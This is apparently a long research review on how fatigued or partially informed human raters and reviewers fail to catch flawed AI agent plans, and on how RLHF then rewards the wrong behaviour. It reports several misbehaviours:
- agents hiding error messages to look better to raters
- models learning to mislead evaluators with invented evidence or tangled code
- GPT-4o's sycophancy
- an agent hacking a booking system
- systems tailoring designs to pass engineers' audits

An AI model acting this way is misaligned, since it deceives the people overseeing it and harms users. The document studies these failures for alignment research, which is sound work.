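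This scoring is harsh in places, since it counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake even though the assistant usually completed that task correctly. The currency exchange is a fairer test, because the plan never worked. The user had asked for two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always left out one of the transactions. At least four in five participants still trusted this plan.

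Tiredness can't explain much of this, since each person saw only six plans, in random order. He et al. suggest that the plans were convincing because they were neatly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. Average quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Editing raised the currency plan's success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, but participants also edited plans that needed no changes. For the alarm task, the success rate was 75–82% among people who could edit, compared with 89–95% among those who couldn't. Editing can't improve a perfect plan, so the results might have been better on a set of tasks with fewer perfect plans. Still, people who can't tell sound plans from flawed ones will make some of the sound ones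 worse.

Checking individual steps helped more, at least on the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. When participants could correct each step, the success rate rose from 3–6% to only 22–23%. He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the execution helped more consistently than involving them in the planning. This is a reason to be cautious about the 39% rejection rate for plans, since people who examine a plan more closely do not necessarily find its faults.

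Editing plans increased participants' mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking steps increased their effort. Participants also became less confident about whichever stage they took part in, but were no better at deciding what to trust.

The participants had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, and current ones would probably avoid a mistake as simple as combining two transactions. People might still miss the mistakes that remain, because a stronger model's flawed plans may look even more convincing.

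### Shortcuts that experienced developers take

People with more expertise and more at stake might review more carefully. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used coding agents several times a week. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Some reviewed very thoroughly, and one said he read and approved every line. But the interviews also revealed four common shortcuts:

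- Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." He had taken the time to review the code carefully, but he didn't know enough to judge it.

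The developers had practical reasons for these shortcuts. Code that someone else has written takes longer to understand, and agents produce a lot of it. An agent may also change other parts of the code while fixing one fault, so the developer has to review everything again after each correction. Most of the developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. The interviews relied on developers' descriptions of their own habits, so they don't show how many errors those habits let through.

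A rater who reads only the plan gives the agent credit for it, whatever the agent does afterwards. If Maria's assistant proposes a sensible train but books a different one, and Maria reads only the proposal, she will rate the journey highly.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a larger survey, found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents had nearly three times the odds of approving actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. Those working on safety-critical software reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These findings are self-reported and can't show that awareness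 causes carelessness, but they don't support the idea that warning people about the dangers is enough to make them review well.

People may get better at overseeing agents with practice, as they did at judging search results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) reject this comparison in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that someone using a search engine reads a result and then decides what to do with it, whereas someone overseeing an agent has to authorise actions while keeping track of a long plan already under way. They also argue that relying on agents erodes the skills needed for review. Theirs is a position paper that draws on earlier research, with no new experiment on whether people adapt.

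### Review as a finite capacity

If each review uses up some of a person's attention, asking for more reviews can make the results worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this possibility with a simulation. An automated guard estimates the risk of each action an agent proposes. It lets low-risk actions through and sends the others to a reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many reviews have come before:

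r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they tire. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, many of them chosen because they were hard to classify. The guard lets dangerous actions through if it sends too few to the reviewer, but sending too many tires the reviewer with harmless ones. The table shows the best compromise for three levels of capacity.

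| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewer took part. Turan acknowledges that the advantage of reviewing less follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. He also assumed that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

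Even a much worse reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by reviewing fewer commands. Suppose 20 of 100 commands are dangerous, and a person catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 they review and 5% after that. Reviewing all 100 in random order catches 10 × 0.17 + 10 × 0.05, or 2.2 dangerous commands on average. If the person reviews only the 40 most suspicious commands, and these include 16 of the dangerous ones, they catch 16 × 0.17, or about 2.7 on average. The benefit depends on choosing well, because a shortlist with 12 or fewer dangerous commands would do worse than reviewing everything.

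### When tired raters make the same mistake

Tiredness affects training data differently depending on whether it makes raters careless or biased. Suppose attentive raters prefer plan A to plan B 80% of the time. If tiredness makes them choose at random in half of all comparisons, A wins 65% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead over B shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.62. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate more precise, so the developer can still learn which plan is better.

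Suppose attentive raters prefer a sound plan to a more polished but flawed one 60% of the time, and tired raters do so only 25% of the time. If tired raters make half of the comparisons, the sound plan wins 42.5% of the time. The reward model will score the flawed plan higher, and collecting more comparisons in the same way would only make that result more certain.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that something like this may happen in RLHF. They use "rater state" to mean a person's mood, attention and self-control while rating. If a share f of the comparisons comes from people in an altered state, and that state changes the chance of preferring one response by δ, the overall preference moves by

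shift = f × δ

In their example, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so the shift is three points. If two equally good responses were compared with each other, the favoured one would then win 53% of the time. The reward model would score it 0.12 points higher, and reinforcement learning could enlarge that lead. With the KL penalty β at 0.1, the policy that maximises the objective would give the favoured response about 77% of the time, if the two responses started out equally likely.

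The judgements of raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also shift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much statistical information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure, though not larger. Raters who share a bias will also agree with one another, so checks based on agreement may not reveal the bias.

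They hypothesise that distress may lead raters who spend long periods reading about abuse or self-harm to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort over those that move on to practical help. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review harmful posts, with little direct evidence about people who compare model responses. The figures for f, δ and the correlation are illustrations, not measurements.

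A developer with the right records could test this hypothesis by checking whether a rater's preference for comforting responses grows as they see more distressing material, even when the topic of the prompt and the rating instructions stay the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that stable choices under those conditions would count against it. A developer could test for ordinary tiredness in the same way, by checking whether raters become more likely to choose the shorter or more confident of two plans as a session goes on.

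### From permission prompts to training ratings

People who rate plans for training are likely to have the same difficulty spotting flaws. They often judge a plan before anyone has carried it out, as He and colleagues' participants did, and if they miss a flaw, the plan goes into the data with a good rating. Experts should notice more than people recruited online, but they may lose that advantage outside their field, as in the case of the developer who reviewed Go code.

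Approval fatigue applies less directly to training raters. A permission prompt interrupts someone who wants to get on with their own work, and clicking "approve" ends the interruption. Judging plans is a training rater's job, so they gain nothing by approving a bad one, although they may gain by finishing quickly. A tired user can approve every command, but a rater comparing two plans has to choose one, so a tired rater will choose at random or favour some superficial feature.

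The figure of 50 prompts doesn't apply to experts rating plans. A developer might approve 50 commands in a busy hour, while an expert who spends ten minutes on each plan would need more than eight hours to rate 50. The expert may tire after fewer than 50 plans because each one takes more effort, or after more than 50 because the work is less monotonous.

Mistakes also have different consequences in use and in training. One careless approval in use can let an agent delete a company's files, whereas one careless rating among thousands makes little difference to a reward model. A mistake that many raters share is more serious in training, because the policy learns it and repeats it for every user. Developers can stop a session when a rater gets tired, since an unrated plan only makes the training data slightly smaller, while an unreviewed command may run and do damage.

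These differences are lost if developers train an agent on the approvals people give it in everyday use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A log of approvals doesn't record the reasons for them. If a user approves 200 commands in an afternoon, a training process that counts each approval as a success gives the last the same weight as the first.

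None of these studies measured how training raters' accuracy changed during a session. Developers could do this by planting plans with known flaws among the real ones, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors for people who oversee agents, and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or more training. But checking planted plans takes up rating time. If a rater caught 80% of planted flaws in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, a developer would need about 18 planted plans in each period to distinguish that drop from chance, using the same threshold as before. At ten minutes each, those 36 plans would take six hours.

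Without such checks, a developer may not be able to tell whether the agent is improving or the rater is tiring, since approval rates rise in both cases. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these changes in the agent and the rater can reinforce each other. If tired people approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, and training treats those approvals as success, the agent will produce more such plans, which give the next rater even less reason to look closely.

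## What training rewards when the rater misjudges

As with tired raters, averaging mostly cancels out careless mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose Maria's train journey deserves a rating of 0.4, and 100 people rate it with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. Their average will fall between 0.36 and 0.44 about 95% of the time. If every rater also overlooks the tight connection, and this adds 0.4 to each rating, the average will settle near 0.8, and adding more raters won't correct it.

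*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result by Skalse and colleagues. If raters see everything the agent does and their inconsistency follows the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons reveal the true value of every course of action, up to a constant that doesn't affect which one is best.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that even a shared error is harmless if it raises every plan's score by the same amount, because the ranking stays correct. An error does damage when it favours some plans over others. If raters overvalue cheap tickets, for example, the agent learns to book them.

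Random errors still matter when ratings are few. Suppose 100 journeys all deserve 0.4 and one person rates each once, with the same random error as before. The highest rating will be about 0.9 on average, so training that favours the top-rated journey favours one that was rated too high by chance. A second rater would give that journey 0.4 on average, so a second rating would usually reveal the error.

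### Over-optimisation

How much harm a systematic error does depends on how far training pursues the predicted rating. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example, which fits plans well. Before reinforcement learning, an agent produces a good plan (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. Suppose the bad plan scores 1 for tone and the others score 0. The predicted ratings are:

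- good plan: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54
- mediocre plan: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- bad plan: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64

The reward model gives the bad plan the highest score, but a developer who tested the model on the starting agent's plans would probably not notice, because nearly all of those plans are good or mediocre and the model ranks them correctly. The table shows which plans the best policy under the RLHF objective produces as the developer lowers β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting agent.

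| β | Good plans | Mediocre plans | Bad plans | Predicted rating | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 28% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mainly replaces mediocre plans with good ones, so true quality rises. Once few mediocre plans remain, the predicted rating can rise further only if bad plans replace good ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this over-optimisation as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it.

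Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters and supplied the labels for training other reward models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the trained reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. The gold score followed a simple curve:

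R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and how much data it was trained on. If a is 3 and b is 1, the gold score is 3 at a distance of 1 and about 6.5 at a distance of 4. It peaks at about 7.4, when the distance is also about 7.4, and the gain is gone by a distance of about 20. For any values of a and b, the gold score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaked.

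The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with quality judged by GPT-4.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality under an imperfect reward model can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on which behaviour the reward model's errors favour.

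### Measurements from 2026

The pattern persists in newer kinds of training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria that an answer should meet. In one run on medical questions, the researchers tracked performance on questions not used in training. The trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the score that training aimed to raise kept climbing, to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak. The models were small by current standards, with at most eight billion parameters.

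*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that, across three model families, between 41% and 66% of the gain in predicted reward had no matching gain in true quality. True quality levelled off in these runs.

The policies' faults matched the errors in their reward models. Neither reward model checked facts. One gave high scores to confident, specific statements, and policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other gave high scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it deflected factual questions 67% to 98% of the time. As in Gao and colleagues' work, reward models supplied the standard of true quality, so these percentages don't show how many people the answers would have fooled.

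Wang and colleagues also tested audits, in which a policy loses reward if a check finds a fault. When the expected penalty was the same, frequent mild penalties worked better than rare severe ones. Auditing at random was as efficient per audit as choosing what to audit.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new human feedback, as Ye and Benton did with their graders. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. A better test score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work better in training. The survey describes reward models that reason before they give a verdict. They consistently beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when they were used to train the policy.

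### When the rater sees only part of the work

One common source of systematic error is partial observability, the condition of a rater who sees only some of what the agent did. Lang and colleagues analyse a rater who reads a record of the agent's work, such as a log file, and infers the rest. Different events can leave the same record. The rater considers everything that might have happened, judges how likely each possibility is, and rates the record by the average value. Call this average the apparent value of the work, as opposed to its true value. The rater can be wrong in two directions:

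overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation error = max(0, true value − apparent value)

If Maria thinks a journey is worth 0.4 and it is actually worth 0.1, her overestimation error is 0.3 and her underestimation error is zero.

Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they reflected true value, so it favours the policy with the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues compare that policy with the one that is truly best and define two ways in which it can be worse:

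- Deceptive inflation: the policy causes more overestimation on average than the best policy does, and its work looks better to the rater.
- Overjustification: the policy causes less underestimation on average than the best policy does, but its work is truly worse.

"Deceptive" here means that the policy systematically creates false beliefs because they lead to better ratings. It doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

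Overjustification is less obvious, because giving the rater more information is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan.

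### Hiding an error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. Installing a set of drivers is worth 1 point. The agent can then try to install a second package, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also turn off error messages before trying. The user dislikes hidden failures, so we assume that hiding one subtracts another point.

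A hidden failure leaves the same log as no attempt at all. If the rater considers the two equally likely, that log has an apparent value halfway between 1 (the agent stopped after the drivers) and −5 (it hid a failure), which is −2. An openly reported failure is worth −4, and the rater can see that. With a 50% chance of success, the three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
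|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try the second package, errors shown | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the second package, errors hidden | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

RLHF therefore favours hiding errors, although showing them is better for the user. The rater overestimates the policy by 1.5 points on average, so this is a case of deceptive inflation.

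A more suspicious rater can remove this incentive to hide errors. If the rater thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that a short log conceals a failure, the short log looks worse to them than a log that openly reports a failure.

But suspicion can also make a sensible agent look bad. Suppose the second package has only a 10% chance of installing correctly, and the rater is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point. To this rater, though, stopping looks worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5), or −4.4. An open attempt looks worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4), or −2.5, which is also its true value. In this error, called overjustification, RLHF favours the open attempt because an honest failure looks better to the rater than a short log they distrust, and it loses 3.5 points compared with stopping.

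In a second example, making the rater more or less trusting can't solve the problem. Failed installations appear in the ordinary log, but successful ones don't. A successful installation is worth 5 points and a failed one −1, and the chance of success is again 50%. The agent can produce a detailed log that proves success, but the user finds such logs tiresome, so suppose a detailed log of a success subtracts 1 point. The table counts only the value of this installation. When the ordinary log shows no failure, the trusting rater is 90% sure that the installation succeeded, and the suspicious rater is 10% sure.

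| Policy | True value | Apparent value to trusting rater | Apparent value to suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with the ordinary log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the rater is trusting, RLHF favours an agent that does nothing, because the rater assumes a silent log means the installation succeeded. It favours an agent that produces a detailed log when the rater is suspicious, and that policy is half a point worse than the best one. RLHF doesn't lead to the best policy at any level of trust, because an agent that skips the installation always leaves a silent log, while one that tries it leaves an error message half the time.

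Lang and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that the same events always leave the same record. If RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the best policy doesn't tie with it for the highest apparent value, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Collecting more comparisons won't prevent this, because the proof already allows for unlimited data.

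The proof also assumes that raters correctly calculate averages from their beliefs, which real people often don't. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect results in practice to be at least as bad. When they checked the examples in experiments with a simulated rater, a learner with an accurate model of the rater's beliefs in some cases found the best policy where standard RLHF had not.

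### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes mistakes harder for people to catch. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The starting models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, had seven billion parameters each.

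The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs. One run used a reward model trained on human judgements of answers and arguments, and the other used one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programming, there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had judged programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

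They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The readers could consult the story, and the students could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, reward from judgements of answers | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
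|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three runs, but correctness barely improved in any of them. In one reading run, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. They put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

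Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, which revealed its mistake. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed them all. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and evaluators easily found its error because the code was clearer.

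For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the same questions for each task. Correctness rose this time, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, training had rewarded right answers regardless of the argument, so the arguments stayed weak and evaluators tended to say they weren't sure. A developer who compared models by their gain in human approval would probably have chosen the ones that had become more persuasive over the ones that had become more accurate.

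### What a check of the code found

The reading results turned out to be weaker evidence than they first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found two problems:

- The code cut each story to a small fraction of its length before the model saw it. When they asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.
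- The reward models never saw the story at all. They could tell whether an argument sounded good, but not whether the story supported it.

The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In repeated runs of the original code, it learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general preferences, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the predicted reward rose, so the original decline seems to have depended on the older setup as well as on the missing text.

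They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reading run or the programming run. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters have no time to check long texts, and that many companies cut long texts in training. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

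Their reason for withholding the story from the reward model is plausible, and doing so makes the reward model an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' rater. But it doesn't justify cutting the story given to the model being trained. Without the relevant passage, that model can't learn to answer correctly, however good its reward. The reading experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make a model more persuasive when it can't learn to be accurate, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF does so. The experiment did still find that people with the full story approved many more wrong answers after training. The programming result is stronger evidence, since most of the problems were complete and the reward depended partly on whether the programs worked.

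Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They note that systems in public use have already misled people because developers trained them on feedback from users. Unlike hired raters, users rate answers about their own lives and opinions, and nobody pays them to be accurate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model is sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

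OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company said this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

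Adding a signal can have this effect even if the main signal is still correct. Suppose a user asks about a risky business idea. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 30% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.55. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.6. The two score equally at about 43%. A developer who raised the share from 30% to 40% would see training still favour the frank answer, and might not expect a further small increase to reverse that.

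OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish how it weighted its training signals or a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the explanation doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

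The user trial was particularly unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which agreeable answers could improve. The expert testers instead judged by the company's written principles for model behaviour, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

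This is one company's account of one version of a model that first came out in May 2024, so it doesn't show how sycophantic the models in use in late 2026 are. To measure that, a developer needs a test that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased. It could submit the same flawed plan twice, once as a user who loves it and once as a user who has doubts. If the model praises the plan to the first user and criticises it to the second, its answer depends on the user's opinion rather than the plan.

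## What the agent learns about its rater

Training on approval makes knowledge of people useful to a model, because a rating depends on the person who gives it. A model that praises a plan to its author and criticises it to a doubter has learned about people as well as plans.

To predict that Maria will rate the train journey 0.8, her assistant has to learn that she likes cheap tickets, hasn't studied the timetable, reads plans between meetings, and tends to overlook short connections. An assistant with complete information about railways but none about Maria's habits would predict 0.1, the plan's real worth, and would be wrong by 0.7. If it had learned her tastes but not that she reads plans in a hurry, it would predict 0.4.

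A human model is any part of a system that makes its predictions depend on facts about people. It can be much simpler than a detailed simulation of Maria's mind. A rule that adds 0.4 to the score of any cheap journey with a tight connection is a crude model of her, and a reward model could easily learn it.

### Predicting worth and predicting ratings

Suppose Maria marks 100 plans as good or bad. She judges 90 correctly and gets 10 wrong, and her mistakes follow a pattern: all 10 are bad plans with a tight connection, and she approves every one. Two hypotheses could explain her marks:

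- Worth: Maria approves good plans and rejects bad ones.
- Ratings: Maria does the same, except that she approves any plan with a tight connection.

Both hypotheses allow a 5% chance that any mark is a random slip, such as pressing the wrong button. For the 90 plans she judged correctly, they fit equally well. For each of the other 10, the first hypothesis gives her actual mark a probability of 5% and the second gives it 95%, which favours the second by 19 to 1. Over all 10 plans, the odds are

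19¹⁰ ≈ 6,000,000,000,000 to 1

so the evidence favours the hypothesis that includes her mistakes by about six trillion to one.

Raising the first hypothesis's assumed rate of slips to 10% of marks, which matches Maria's record, still leaves the odds against it at nearly 800 billion to one. The odds are this high because the mistakes follow a pattern. If they didn't, no simple rule would predict them, and the second hypothesis would lose its advantage.

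Training puts the same pressure on reward models, since it penalises them by −log P for each recorded choice. A model that predicted worth would be penalised by about 3 for each of the 10 mistakes, and one that predicted ratings by about 0.05. More ratings of the same kind only increase the pressure. With 1,000 plans and 100 such mistakes, the odds against the first hypothesis would have 128 digits.

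### What could favour worth

A learner that prefers simple explanations might still choose the first hypothesis, because it needs no rule about connections. In the usual formal version of this preference, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior probability. Odds of six trillion to one correspond to about 42 bits, so the learner would choose the first hypothesis only if the rule about Maria's mistakes took more than 42 extra bits to describe, or roughly five typed characters. With 100 mistakes in the data, the learner would still accept the rule if it were ten times as long.

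Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a deeper difficulty. They describe a person by a reward function, which contains what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Several strange accounts fit any behaviour perfectly:

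- The person wants nothing in particular and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants exactly what they do at every moment and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always chooses the worst option.

These accounts are also simple. The sensible account, in which Maria wants to arrive on time but reads too quickly, is probably more complex than any of them. The opposite account, in which she wants to miss the wedding and her planner reverses her wants, is about as complex as the sensible one. So a preference for simplicity can't be relied on to find the sensible account. Armstrong and Mindermann call part of this argument semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that made the sensible account very short.

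They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. One assumption that suits approval training is that Maria's ratings count for more when she has studied the timetable.

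Ratings made with better information can then help if the developer records which ones they are. Suppose Maria spends a free evening reviewing 20 of the 100 plans, chosen at random, and corrects the two mistakes she finds. If the developer mixes the new marks with the old ones, the 10 hasty approvals still outweigh the two corrections by about 17 billion (19⁸) to one. If the developer labels the careful marks, the two corrections favour, by 361 to one, the hypothesis that her careful ratings are free of the mistake. The developer can then train the agent to predict careful ratings, as Christiano intended.

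The agent may know things that even a careful rater doesn't, such as the engineering work on Maria's line, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond ratings. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, stresses the difference between what a model knows and what its training rewards. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would not realise that its owner valued a house of cards. A current language model probably would, but she now worries that developers don't know how to turn this knowledge into a training target, so they use a reward learned from flawed feedback instead.

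In her example, a user asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The agent hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. That rating rewards the hack, even though the agent could know that the user would object to it.

Asking the model what people want could provide some of the missing evidence. Dragan finds this promising but not yet reliable. In her 2024 example, a model asked for a yes or no with an explanation rejected a scheme to make people merely believe they were happy, but it accepted the scheme when asked only for a yes or no. Later models may be more consistent, but a consistent answer could still be a prediction of what people would like to hear.

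### The case against modelling people

An agent that predicts approval has to model its rater to some extent. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this is a reason to look for other designs. Their essay *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge it, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. By a human model, they mean a model of these procedures. A system that fits the procedures too closely may satisfy them without giving people what they want on reflection.

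Their main argument concerns audits. Suppose a very capable system designs a transport network for a city, and engineers review its proposals before anything is built. The engineers can judge only whether a design looks good to them. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system couldn't have tailored it to the engineers. But a system that learned from human approval may have found designs that look better to the engineers than they are for the city.

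As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a system's designs are sound, and engineers pass 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. Then 82% of the designs they pass are sound. If the system learns enough about the engineers' habits to raise the pass rate for flawed designs to 80%, that share falls to 53%. The engineers are as careful as before, but their approval is now only weak evidence that a design is sound, since half of all the designs were sound to begin with.

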